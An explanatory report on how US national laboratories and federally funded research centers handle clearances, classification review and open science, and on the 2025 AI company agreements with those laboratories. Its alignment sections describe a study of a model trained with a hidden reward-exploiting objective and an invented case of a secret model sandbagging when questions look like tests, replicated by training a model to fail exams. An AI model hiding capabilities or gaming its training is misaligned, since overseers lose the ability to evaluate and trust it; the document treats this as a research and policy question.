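# National Laboratories and Federally Funded Research Centers as Cleared Partners for AI Safety Work

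## What are national laboratories and federally funded research centers?

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research institution that a university, nonprofit or company runs for a US government agency over the long term. Sixteen of the 17 Department of Energy (DOE) national laboratories are FFRDCs, including Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bombs. So are the centers that the nonprofits MITRE and RAND operate for the Department of Defense and other agencies. Many of these institutions employ people with security clearances to work on secret programs, and also publish ordinary science. Since 2024, AI companies have worked with several of them, largely to find out whether advanced models could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. It is less clear whether these institutions would study how to make such models behave as their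 developers intend, particularly if the government took control of the most advanced AI.

In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background report for Congress, Gallo (2026) counts 41 FFRDCs and 12 agencies that sponsor or co-sponsor them. The official register, the *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), has the same 41 entries. Some sources give 42, the number in the NCSES survey for fiscal year 2024. The difference is probably the Green Bank Observatory, a radio astronomy site that lost its separate status in October 2024. FFRDCs carried out over $31 billion of federally funded research and development in 2024, or 17 percent of the total, up from 5 percent in 1953.

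### Legal form

The rules for FFRDCs are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for purchasing. Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a center exists to meet a "special long-term research or development need" that neither the agency's staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The sponsor is the agency that funds the center and is responsible for its overall use. The reason for using a contractor dates to the Second World War, when the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to develop the atomic bomb. Gallo explains that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, which makes it easier for a center to recruit scientists.

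The sponsor and the center sign a written sponsoring agreement. FAR's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires it to include, at a minimum, a statement of the center's purpose and mission, terms for closing the center and dividing its assets, and rules on whether the center may accept work from anyone but the sponsor. An agreement lasts at most five years, and after a review the sponsor can renew it for up to five more. Renewals can continue for decades. RAND, for example, has operated Project Air Force, its center for the US Air Force, since 1946.

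In return for this commitment, the center's staff may use government facilities and see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data, which a normal contractor may not. The center must act objectively and independently, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor, though not to the public. One reason an AI company might trust a center with an unreleased model is that this legal form exists partly to let centers handle other firms' confidential material.

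The same access would give a center an unfair advantage over private firms, so an FFRDC may not compete with them for federal contracts. It may work for organizations other than its sponsor only when the private sector cannot do the work. Businesses funded less than 1 percent of research spending at FFRDCs in fiscal year 2020, according to figures in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). The ban on competing does not necessarily extend to the parent organization. MITRE and RAND can bid for contracts or take other funding outside their FFRDCs, so a RAND study is not necessarily FFRDC work.

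A center also cannot choose a new field on its own. All work that an agency places with an FFRDC must fit the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. To change the basic purpose, the sponsor must confirm that no existing source can meet the need, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead unless a law requires the change, inform the White House science office and get approval from the agency's head. The FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the regulation, has rewritten these rules in plainer language as Subpart 35.4 of the *FAR Overhaul*, with the same substance. Agencies already apply the new text through temporary deviations from the old one, according to the National Law Review, and the FAR Council began formal rulemaking with four proposed rules in June 2026.

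A sponsor can therefore order alignment research from an existing center if the work plausibly falls within the center's mission or special competency. Creating a new center would be harder, at least at the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). Every annual defense spending bill since 1993 has barred the department from establishing new FFRDCs. Congress also caps the staff time the department may buy from its existing centers each year, and defense officials told government auditors in 2018 that demand was well above the cap. DOE's control is looser. At its science laboratories, outside work triggers an in-depth review if it exceeds 20 percent of the laboratory's operating budget.

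### The three kinds of center

The National Science Foundation sorts the 41 FFRDCs into three kinds, using a scheme from the Department of Defense. The 26 research and development laboratories develop and prototype new technology and transfer it to industry. The ten study and analysis centers advise agencies on policy and strategy. The five systems engineering and integration centers help agencies specify, choose and test complex systems. Most of the money goes to the laboratories. The fiscal year 2024 spending figures in Gallo's appendix add up to about $27.1 billion for laboratories, $3.3 billion for systems engineering centers and $0.9 billion for study and analysis centers.

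The table covers the main defense, homeland security and cybersecurity centers run by five operators that often come up in discussions of AI. The spending figures are for federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024.

| Operator | Center | Sponsor | Kind | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | National Security Engineering Center | Defense | Systems engineering | 1,431.7 |
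| MITRE | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | Systems engineering | 250.3 |
| MITRE | National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | Commerce (NIST) | Systems engineering | 23.6 |
| RAND | National Defense Research Institute | Defense | Study and analysis | 71.5 |
| RAND | Project Air Force | Air Force | Study and analysis | 47.8 |
| RAND | Arroyo Center | Army | Study and analysis | 37.7 |
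| RAND | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | Study and analysis | 77.6 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Systems and Analyses Center | Defense | Study and analysis | 234.6 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Center for Communications and Computing | National Security Agency | Laboratory | 85.2 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Lincoln Laboratory | Defense | Laboratory | 1,360.6 |
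| Carnegie Mellon University | Software Engineering Institute | Defense | Laboratory | 147.4 |

MITRE runs three more centers, one each for aviation, Medicare and Medicaid, and tax and benefits agencies. The Institute for Defense Analyses, another nonprofit, has a third center that advises on science policy. The operators differ greatly in size. RAND's four FFRDCs together spent about $235 million, a tenth of MITRE's total and about a sixth of what Lincoln Laboratory alone spent.

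Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute are FFRDCs run by universities. University-affiliated research centers (UARCs) do similar work but are a separate legal category. All 15 have sponsors in the Department of Defense, and the best known is the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. A UARC must belong to a university and include education in its mission, and it has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for public and private contracts. It also has lighter oversight, because the military service or agency that sponsors it supervises it directly, while the department's primary sponsor must approve all of an FFRDC's work before it goes on contract.

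### Weapons laboratories and open-science laboratories

DOE's own employees run the National Energy Technology Laboratory, so only 16 of the 17 national laboratories appear on the master list. The other 16 are usually called "government-owned, contractor-operated", meaning that the government provides the facilities and sets the mission, and the contractor employs the scientists. The 2021 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* used that phrase for FFRDCs in general. The description fits the national laboratories better than the centers of MITRE and RAND, which are units within private nonprofits.

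A laboratory can continue operating under a new contractor. The University of California ran Los Alamos until 2006, a company called Los Alamos National Security ran it until 2018, and Triad National Security has run it since. DOE awarded the contract to Triad after concerns about its predecessor's performance, including on health and safety. But the University of California, which was part of the earlier management team, is also a partner in Triad.

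DOE keeps federal staff at each site to supervise daily operations, and observers disagree about how much supervision is right. Three think tanks of differing politics, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, complained in a 2013 joint report that these officials delay routine decisions that research managers should make. Those who want tighter control can point to 2004, when Los Alamos closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student.

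The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other components. The three laboratories accounted for $10.7 billion of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024, about a third of the total for all 41 FFRDCs.

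The open-science laboratories mainly do research that anyone may read. DOE's Office of Science oversees ten laboratories, among them Argonne, Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley, and outside scientists can apply to use their accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers. But Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, which are also Office of Science laboratories, do classified national security work too, and scientists at the weapons laboratories publish in ordinary journals after a review. Security rules are still tighter at the weapons laboratories. A provision that Congress enacted in December 2025 requires a background investigation of every employee there who works in or around a place where secret nuclear data is present, according to FedLexGraph's *Chapter 605*, an unofficial copy of the US Code.

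### Clearances and Restricted Data

A security clearance is an official decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. The three levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much harm disclosure could do. Disclosing Secret information could cause serious damage to national security, and disclosing Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. Even with a clearance, a person may see a particular item only if their duties require it, a rule called need-to-know. Some intelligence and special programs add further conditions, such as a polygraph test. Buildings and computer systems need their own approval before they can hold classified material, so a company with a few cleared employees cannot necessarily do classified work in its own offices.

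Nuclear information comes under a separate system based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. DOE's regulations (beginning with eCFR's *§ 1045.5 What is the purpose of this part?*) define "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that DOE has declassified or moved to another category.

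The Department of Energy (DOE) grants its own clearances, which it calls access authorizations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* compares the L authorization to a Secret clearance and the Q authorization to a Top Secret one. The match is imperfect because DOE treats Restricted Data as more sensitive than other information classified at the same level, so Secret Restricted Data requires a Q. Someone who holds a Top Secret clearance, with an investigation less than five years old, can obtain a Q without a new investigation.

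New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified from the moment it exists until DOE's director of classification has ruled on it, whereas most other secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them. The regulations also cover information that private people and companies generate. If an AI developer asks its own model how to design a nuclear weapon and the model gives a good answer, the developer may therefore have produced Restricted Data on an ordinary computer. It would also need someone with a Q authorization and knowledge of weapon design to tell whether the answer was good. Such people work mainly at the weapons laboratories and the NNSA, so outside testing for nuclear dangers is close to unavoidable. Biology and computer security have no equivalent of Restricted Data, and companies can do much more of the testing in those fields themselves.

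### Security testing and alignment research

Security testing measures whether a model can help cause serious harm, such as a nuclear, biological or cyber attack, or whether outsiders can attack or steal the model itself. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND published an early test of the first kind in January 2024. Small teams posed as attackers planning a mass-casualty biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable each plan was, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. The models in that test are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the method is typical. The danger comes from a person with bad intentions, and testers measure how much the model adds to what that person could do without it.

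Alignment research includes work on making a model's aims and behavior match what its developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring used during its training. They then asked four teams, none of which knew the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, and the fourth team, which lacked that access, did not. The experiment tested whether people can discover what a model is trying to do when the model does not reveal it, and it did not involve an attacker.

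Security testing and alignment research both use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, and some tests are hard to classify. A trial of whether a model can break out of a closed computer system measures a cyber skill. If nobody told the model to break out and the researchers want to know why it did, the work is alignment research. The RAND test needed specialists who could judge an attack plan, and a nuclear version would need specialists with security clearances. The Anthropic experiment needed no secret knowledge, but the developer had to provide access to the model and its training data. A research center's clearances and knowledge of weapons therefore prepare it well for security testing but do not give it the access to models that much alignment research requires.

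## How do these centers connect classified programs with open science?

Most alignment research appears in open papers, and other groups can repeat the experiments if they have access to similar models. A laboratory that studied a secret model would need to draw on outside ideas and release at least some of its findings. The national laboratories have done this with nuclear weapons science for decades, and many of the same procedures would apply to AI work.

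### Separate areas, shared staff

The weapons laboratories keep classified and open work in separate areas and on separate computer networks, and they often duplicate equipment. Livermore, for example, installed wall-sized displays for viewing simulations in both its classified and unclassified facilities, as Larzelere (2009) reports in *Delivering Insight*, a history of weapons supercomputing commissioned by the laboratory. Open papers and software can move to the classified side fairly easily, but much less moves back because someone has to review it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* (the abbreviations stand for Restricted Data and two related categories), staff must protect an unreviewed draft as if it held the most sensitive information it might contain.

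Many scientists at these centers work on both classified programs and open research. They can take general skills and a sense of which problems matter from one to the other, but not classified facts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) also forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on such information when it appears in the open literature, because a comment could reveal that it is accurate. If an outside researcher published a model's answer to a question about weapon design, a cleared scientist could not publicly say whether the answer was right.

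Joint appointments formalize this double role. For example, when the University of California managed Los Alamos and Livermore, scientists could hold posts at both the university and a laboratory. Scientists with joint appointments bring students, collaborators and new methods into the laboratory, and can publish their university work but not their classified results.

### Research funds and agreements

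Laboratory-directed research and development funds pay for projects the laboratory's own scientists propose. For the weapons laboratories, Congress sets the amount at 5 to 7 percent of the national security funding they receive from DOE. The laboratory selects the projects with DOE's agreement, and the results may be open or classified. These funds are probably the easiest way to start a small alignment project without waiting for a sponsor to order one, as long as it serves a DOE mission.

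A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) covers joint research with a company, university or other partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but it cannot give the partner money. The partner can contribute money and proprietary material, such as an unreleased model. The law allows the parties to withhold commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years, so a laboratory can receive a great deal from a partner under a CRADA while very little is published.

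Outside parties can also pay a laboratory for work, an arrangement DOE calls a strategic partnership project. Larzelere mentions the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security as customers of the weapons laboratories. The customer supplies the question, often with sensitive data, and has a lot of influence over who sees the results. DOE's order on classification decisions, *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), still requires approved classification guidance for work in a classified subject area, even when DOE does not fund it.

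User facilities, such as X-ray sources and open supercomputers, are the most open arrangement. Outside scientists usually pay nothing if they intend to publish. A company that wants to keep its results private normally pays the full cost.

### Review before publication

A classification guide lists which facts about a program are secret, and at what level. A trained employee called a derivative classifier compares each document with the guide. *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, a notice from the DOE contractor UCOR, defines a classified subject area as any area for which classification guidance exists, and states that even unclassified material in it needs a review. If DOE wrote a guide on the dangerous abilities of AI models, every laboratory paper in that area would need a review.

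A derivative classifier's decision is enough for a document that may contain Restricted Data but will stay inside the system. Public release requires a review by DOE's director of classification or an official with delegated authority. Laboratories add their own procedures. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* tells staff to use a formal "Information Review" for anything meant for a public or unknown audience.

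Classification rules favor openness in some respects. For nuclear information, the Code of Federal Regulations presumes that basic science is unclassified, including mathematics, physics, engineering and biology. The list omits computer science, although mathematics and engineering cover much of it. The director of classification may not classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need. Nobody may classify information to hide an error, spare an organization embarrassment or restrain competition.

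Reviewers also look for unclassified information that is still restricted, including technical data covered by export control laws. Open-science laboratories do this too. Berkeley Lab's *Publications and Software Releases*, for example, tells staff to have papers evaluated for export-controlled information before the laboratory's own publication review.

This part of the process can confuse even the officials who run it. In 2024 someone complained that the weapons laboratories were publishing research in violation of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on exporting military technology. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025) examined three papers from Los Alamos and one from Livermore and did not substantiate the complaint. Los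 Alamos had sent its three papers to a Pentagon review office, which approved them under an exemption in the rules. But NNSA officials said that this office had no authority to interpret what the rules covered, and that they themselves could only advise the laboratories to use a different process. The inspectors recommended asking the State Department for an official opinion. Similar disputes seem likely in AI, where reviewers have fewer precedents.

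The same inspection counted 12,263 journal articles from Los Alamos in 2024 and 1,202 publications from Livermore in fiscal year 2024. Los Alamos sent 94 of these to the Pentagon office, and Livermore sent 96. The tenfold difference in output between two large weapons laboratories suggests that they count publications differently. Still, review leaves room for a lot of open science. The figures do not show how many papers reviewers blocked or how many projects scientists never tried to publish.

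Classified programs can sometimes share a tool even when they cannot share the knowledge behind it, as with the classifier that NNSA and Anthropic built to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. MITRE maintains public catalogues of attack techniques alongside its classified work.

### The academic alliance centers

The best-documented attempt to improve a classified program through open research began in the 1990s. The United States stopped testing nuclear explosives in 1992, so the weapons laboratories needed another way to judge whether aging weapons would still work. DOE set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in 1995 to make those judgments using computer simulation. Scientists normally come to trust a new method after others have criticized it in public, but the laboratories could not publish much of their weapons work. According to Larzelere, ASCI's managers realized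 that universities could apply the same simulation approach to unclassified problems and publish everything.

More than 40 universities attended a meeting for bidders in December 1996. They sent in about 80 short proposals, followed by about 40 full ones, and DOE announced five winners in July 1997. Each center chose a problem about as complex as a weapon simulation:

| University | Subject of the simulation |
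|---|---|
| Chicago | Thermonuclear explosions on and in stars |
| Utah | Explosives in accidental fires |
| Illinois | Solid-fuel rocket motors |
| Caltech | Materials struck by shock waves |
| Stanford | Gas turbine engines |

For a programmer, these problems had a lot in common with simulating a nuclear weapon. Both involved processes at very different scales of size and time, and both needed a program that combined several kinds of physics and ran on thousands of processors. The universities also had to compare their results with experimental data. Caltech said when it won its contract that the universities would not take part in nuclear weapons research.

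Each center received about $4 million to $5 million a year. The American Institute of Physics' policy news service put the plan at $250 million over ten years and reported that the universities would get about 10 percent of the time on DOE's supercomputers (AIP 1997). ASCI also planned smaller university projects of $200,000 to $400,000 a year and began 13 of them, but budget pressure ended these early. Individual laboratories also paid single professors and their students to work on narrower problems.

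Scientists from all three weapons laboratories advised each center, meeting with its researchers formally every spring and talking with them informally the rest of the year. In the fall, a panel of seven reviewers, five of them from outside the national laboratories, assessed the center's work. Dick Watson of Livermore, who helped design the program, told Larzelere that these reviews kept the universities from slipping back into separate departments. After a further peer review, NNSA (2003) extended the program for a final five years.

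Larzelere concludes that all five centers had built working large-scale simulations by 2005. An image of a thermonuclear reaction on the surface of a star, produced by Chicago's FLASH code, appeared on the cover of *Physics Today*. All five universities also created programs in computational simulation, some of them degree programs. This is good evidence that the open half of the arrangement worked, but weaker evidence about the classified half, because Livermore commissioned the history and outsiders cannot inspect the weapons codes to check for benefits.

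NNSA has continued the centers under the name Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program. It chose six universities in 2013, at $3.2 million or $1.6 million a year each, and nine more centers in 2020. In its latest round, NNSA (2025) selected another nine. Five can receive up to $17.5 million each over five years, and the other four up to $5 million each. The largest awards come to $3.5 million a year, less than the original centers received even before adjusting for inflation. NNSA has also run a sister program since 2002 for other research relevant to the stockpile.

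Recruitment has become one of the program's main purposes. NNSA's *Introduction to PSAAP IV* (2023) reports that in the year to September 2022 the centers supported 93 graduate students and 38 postdoctoral researchers, had 60 peer-reviewed papers accepted, and completed 30 laboratory internships. NNSA's sites hired five people from the centers that year. *Strengthening the US Department of Energy's Recruitment Pipeline*, by Holmen, Vergara Larrea and colleagues, reports a higher rate at a later Utah center, where about 43 percent of students went on to a national laboratory. That figure includes laboratories outside NNSA and comes from a single center, to which several of the paper's contributors had belonged.

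Holmen and colleagues also report that Holmen's own compulsory internship contributed nothing to his dissertation, and that a Livermore scientist who advised the center thought its success would be hard to repeat elsewhere once the funding ended. Another contributor, who moved from Utah to Los Alamos, said colleagues there were curious about the center because its problem resembled the laboratory's own but was much smaller. The university team had worked through every part of it in about five years, while people in the weapons program each see only a small piece of theirs.

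NNSA's current terms keep this exchange open but controlled. Its *Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program IV* (2024) requires every project to be unclassified and gives the centers time on unclassified supercomputers. Each graduate student must spend ten weeks at a weapons laboratory, and most research staff must visit for a week every year. The laboratories may collaborate but cannot receive the program's money. Lead researchers must be "U.S. persons", and foreign participants need approval, which may include a counterintelligence review. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) found that American national security research had benefited enormously from foreign talent, but that security concerns made it hard to include international scholars in NNSA's work. Similar rules for AI safety work could exclude many alignment researchers.

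The 2024 call for proposals lists adversarial machine learning and the trustworthiness of AI among its suggested topics, although the aim is better physical simulation. A version for alignment would need a different call, but it could keep the same structure, in which the laboratory has a classified problem, a university works on an open problem of the same kind, and some people understand both.

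### The path of one finding

In this invented example, a team at a weapons laboratory studies a secret frontier model that a federal agency controls. On a test of finding flaws in power-grid software, the model solves 20 of 100 problems. The researchers then train a copy on correct solutions to ten other problems, which should be too few to teach the skill, and the copy solves 70. An older model gains almost nothing from the same training. The researchers conclude that the secret model already had the ability and was hiding it. Further trials suggest that it does so mainly when a question looks like part of a test.

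The team wants other researchers to check the method, so it takes a model that anyone can download, trains it to fail at algebra whenever a question looks like an exam, and shows that the procedure used on the secret model recovers the missing skill. This gives the team a similar result that involves no secrets.

A derivative classifier first compares their draft with the project's classification guide. If the guide does not cover hidden abilities, the question goes to the agency responsible for the subject. For information outside the nuclear categories, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force, gives the agency 30 days to decide. Only an official with "original classification authority" can classify information for the first time. The information must belong to the government, come from work by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall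 into a listed category, such as scientific matters relating to national security or the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

The result on the secret model would probably meet these conditions, because a foreign government could learn what the model can do and how to get around its tests. The algebra experiment probably would not, because the order excludes basic research that is not clearly related to national security. Significant doubt about the need for secrecy also counts against classifying. When only a small part of a document is secret, classifiers should move that part to a classified addendum if practicable.

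The likely outcome looks like this:

| Part of the finding | Who could see it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| General method | The public | The laboratory's classification reviewers, using the agency's guide |
| Code and results on the open model | The public, after an export control check | The laboratory's classification and export control reviewers |
| The fact that the secret model hides an ability | Cleared people with a need to know | An agency official with original classification authority |
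| Test questions, scores and the conditions for hiding | Cleared people with a need to know | An agency official with original classification authority |
| Weights and training data of the secret model | Cleared people with permission to use the model | The agency, and the developer if it keeps rights under its contract |

The public paper could still lose some sentences. Under the order, officials can classify a combination of harmless facts if together they reveal something secret. A remark that the team developed its method "after an unexpected result in government testing" might be enough, particularly if readers know where the authors work. The paper would then present the algebra experiment without explaining what prompted it.

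If the hidden ability were nuclear weapon design, DOE's director of classification would decide instead. The director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information and 90 days from receiving it to make a new decision. Meanwhile, the team must protect the information as at least Secret Restricted Data.

If a private company made the same discovery about its own model without a government contract, the executive order would not normally apply, because the government would neither own nor control the finding. The company could publish it or keep it as a trade secret. Nuclear information is the exception, but only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify what a private party has generated, and DOE must announce the decision in the Federal Register. If the government took control of frontier models, far more alignment findings would become eligible for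 classification.

### Delay, one-way flow and replication

Review takes time even when it ends in approval. Employees of the Department of Energy's (DOE) intelligence office, for example, may wait up to 30 business days for a decision under the *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process*. A dispute can take much longer. Cleared people may challenge a classification decision, and for most non-nuclear secrets the last appeal is to an interagency panel. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, reports in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that more than 1,200 appeals are waiting there, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. Many of these appeals are public requests to release older records, so the backlog does not show how long a new paper would wait. Nuclear classification challenges end inside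 DOE. The right to challenge under the classification order also does not cover documents that an author must submit for prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement.

Information flows mostly toward the classified side. The laboratories can read every paper from an alliance center and try the methods on a weapons code, but the center's students may never learn whether the methods worked. In the hypothetical case, university researchers might spend years improving a test for hidden abilities without hearing that the secret model had learned to defeat it. Ten-week internships do little to close this gap unless the student also has a clearance and a need to know.

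Outsiders could repeat the algebra experiment but not the more important one on the secret model. The alliance centers had an advantage because the same laws of physics apply to a star and a weapon. By contrast, nobody knows whether a small model trained to fail at algebra hides its skill in the same way as a frontier model that came to do so by itself. Los Alamos and Livermore have traditionally dealt with the lack of outside checks by reviewing each other's weapons work in secure settings. A second cleared laboratory could repeat the experiment on the secret model, although the public would have to trust two laboratories that both answer to NNSA.

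## What did the 2025 agreements between AI companies and national laboratories cover?

A laboratory needs a copy of a frontier model to study it on a classified network, and usually only the developer can supply one. In 2025 OpenAI installed its latest reasoning model on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, and Anthropic offered its Claude models to all Livermore staff. Both companies signed memoranda with DOE that December. These agreements mainly covered using AI for science and nuclear weapons work. Security testing comes up mostly as something the parties had already done, and alignment research hardly comes up.

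### OpenAI's model on a weapons supercomputer

OpenAI announced the first agreement on January 30, 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), the company presented it as part of an effort to work with the new Trump administration. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to share. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

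OpenAI listed six kinds of use, including basic science, medicine, protecting the power grid, and detecting biological and cyber threats. It separately described nuclear security work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to a classified network and be used for national security research.

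Neither announcement gave the legal form of the agreement, its length or its price. The form would matter to an alignment researcher. Under a CRADA, the two sides would do research together. If the laboratory bought a service, its scientists would have a tool but probably no right to examine how it worked.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a newer model than o1. This account comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 article by a journalist who had visited the laboratory. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the company's servers.

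On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the Venado supercomputer, on the classified network. Venado was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world, with 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor. The laboratory's planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and ensuring "effective guardrails against biological threats". Staff type questions to the model from their desks, much as the public uses ChatGPT, but the network has no connection to the internet.

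Scientists at Los Alamos also hope to improve the weapons themselves. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help find a less reactive high explosive or make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. These possibilities go well beyond the nuclear security work OpenAI described in January 2025.

Venado's move to the classified network cut off a number of open-science research projects. Los Alamos plans two replacements, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Vox expected both to start in the summer of 2026, but in July the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) still described them as plans.

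Demand for the model was high from the start. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Vox he was surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it." A year into the partnership, the laboratory reported that use of the models on Venado had increased. Heavy use shows that scientists find the model helpful, but it doesn't show that anyone is checking the model's behavior.

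### "Consultations on AI safety"

The January agreement comes closest to addressing alignment in its language on nuclear security. OpenAI promised to review proposed uses carefully and be selective about them, and to have cleared members of its research staff provide "consultations on AI safety."

The most natural reading is that OpenAI would advise the laboratories. For example, if a team at Livermore wanted to use the model to help interpret data from old nuclear tests, an OpenAI researcher with a clearance could hear the details and warn that the model tends to invent numbers in such cases, or that the plan gives it too much freedom to act. The laboratory would get advice about using the model safely, but it would not necessarily learn anything about how OpenAI trained the model or get to test whether the model's aims match what the company intended.

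OpenAI did not say how many cleared researchers would consult, how often they would do so, or whether they could stop a use they considered unsafe. It promised no research or reports. The two Los Alamos announcements and OpenAI's review of the partnership that December do not mention the consultations. They may still take place, since advice on classified work would rarely become public.

Even informal consultations could be useful, because few people both understand how a frontier model is trained and are cleared to see classified work. If the model behaved strangely on a weapons problem, a cleared OpenAI researcher might recognize the cause and know whom to tell at the company. But this would depend on someone happening to notice the behavior.

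Alignment researchers who deliberately look for such problems often need more than chat access to a model. In the Anthropic experiment with a hidden objective, the successful teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. Los Alamos has the weights of o3, so examining that model's internal workings is technically possible there. But in their announcements, OpenAI and the laboratory describe a shared tool for scientists and don't mention permission to examine or retrain the model, or access to its training data.

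The people interviewed at Los Alamos did not seem eager to take up the subject. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, told Vox that colleagues did not discuss the probability of an AI catastrophe: "I don't think I've ever had that conversation." Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, dismissed comparisons with Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. These comments come from a few conversations during one press visit to a laboratory with about 18,000 employees. Scientists can study whether a model follows instructions without believing that AI threatens humanity. Still, if these views are typical, the laboratory would probably not propose much alignment research itself, and a sponsor would have to ask for it.

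### The AI Jam and Claude at Livermore

On February 28, 2025, scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day trying AI models on their own research problems. OpenAI, which organized the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" with the laboratories, put attendance at over 1,000, while The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic* put it at nearly 1,000. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that week. Energy Secretary Chris Wright joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at Oak Ridge and compared the collaboration to the Manhattan Project.

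Anthropic expected the scientists to try Claude on tasks such as searching the literature, planning experiments and writing code, according to FedScoop's *With ‘AI Jam,’ Anthropic, OpenAI pursue work at US national labs*. OpenAI later said that participants also assessed the models' answers and gave structured feedback for developing future systems. The scientists saw what the models could do, and the companies got expert opinions on problems that most of their own staff could not judge.

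The Jam tested whether the models were useful, not how much they could help an attacker, which was the subject of Anthropic's earlier security work with NNSA. It could also have produced some evidence about alignment, for example if a model's answer included a false claim to have checked a calculation. But a day of mixed research problems is a poor way to find out why a model behaves this way.

The largest deployment of the year was at Livermore. In July 2025, the laboratory extended Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organizations, to about 10,000 scientists and other staff, according to the company's announcement, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. The expansion followed a pilot program, the AI Jam, and a March event where about 3,200 Livermore employees saw the product.

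Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence among the fields that would benefit from Livermore's use of Claude, along with fusion energy, materials science and the detection of biological threats. It also mentioned teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but did not state that Claude would run on a classified network. The security features it described, such as single sign-on and audit logs, are standard in software for large employers. Customers of such products normally use the model on servers run by the developer or a cloud company and do not receive the weights. Livermore therefore probably had less access to the model itself than Los Alamos had to o3, though it had many more potential users than the typical research project.

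### The Genesis Mission and its memoranda

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy (DOE) program to speed up research with AI. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. DOE is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. The goal is to double what American researchers achieve within ten years. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), released in December, announced the first investments, worth more than $320 million.

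Congress had already given DOE $150 million to build scientific AI models with industry, through a budget law called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The law calls for "self-improving AI models." In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that an AI model helps design an experiment or simulation, the laboratory runs it, and the results become training data for the next model. AI companies are short of new high-quality data, which the laboratories can offer in return for the companies' models.

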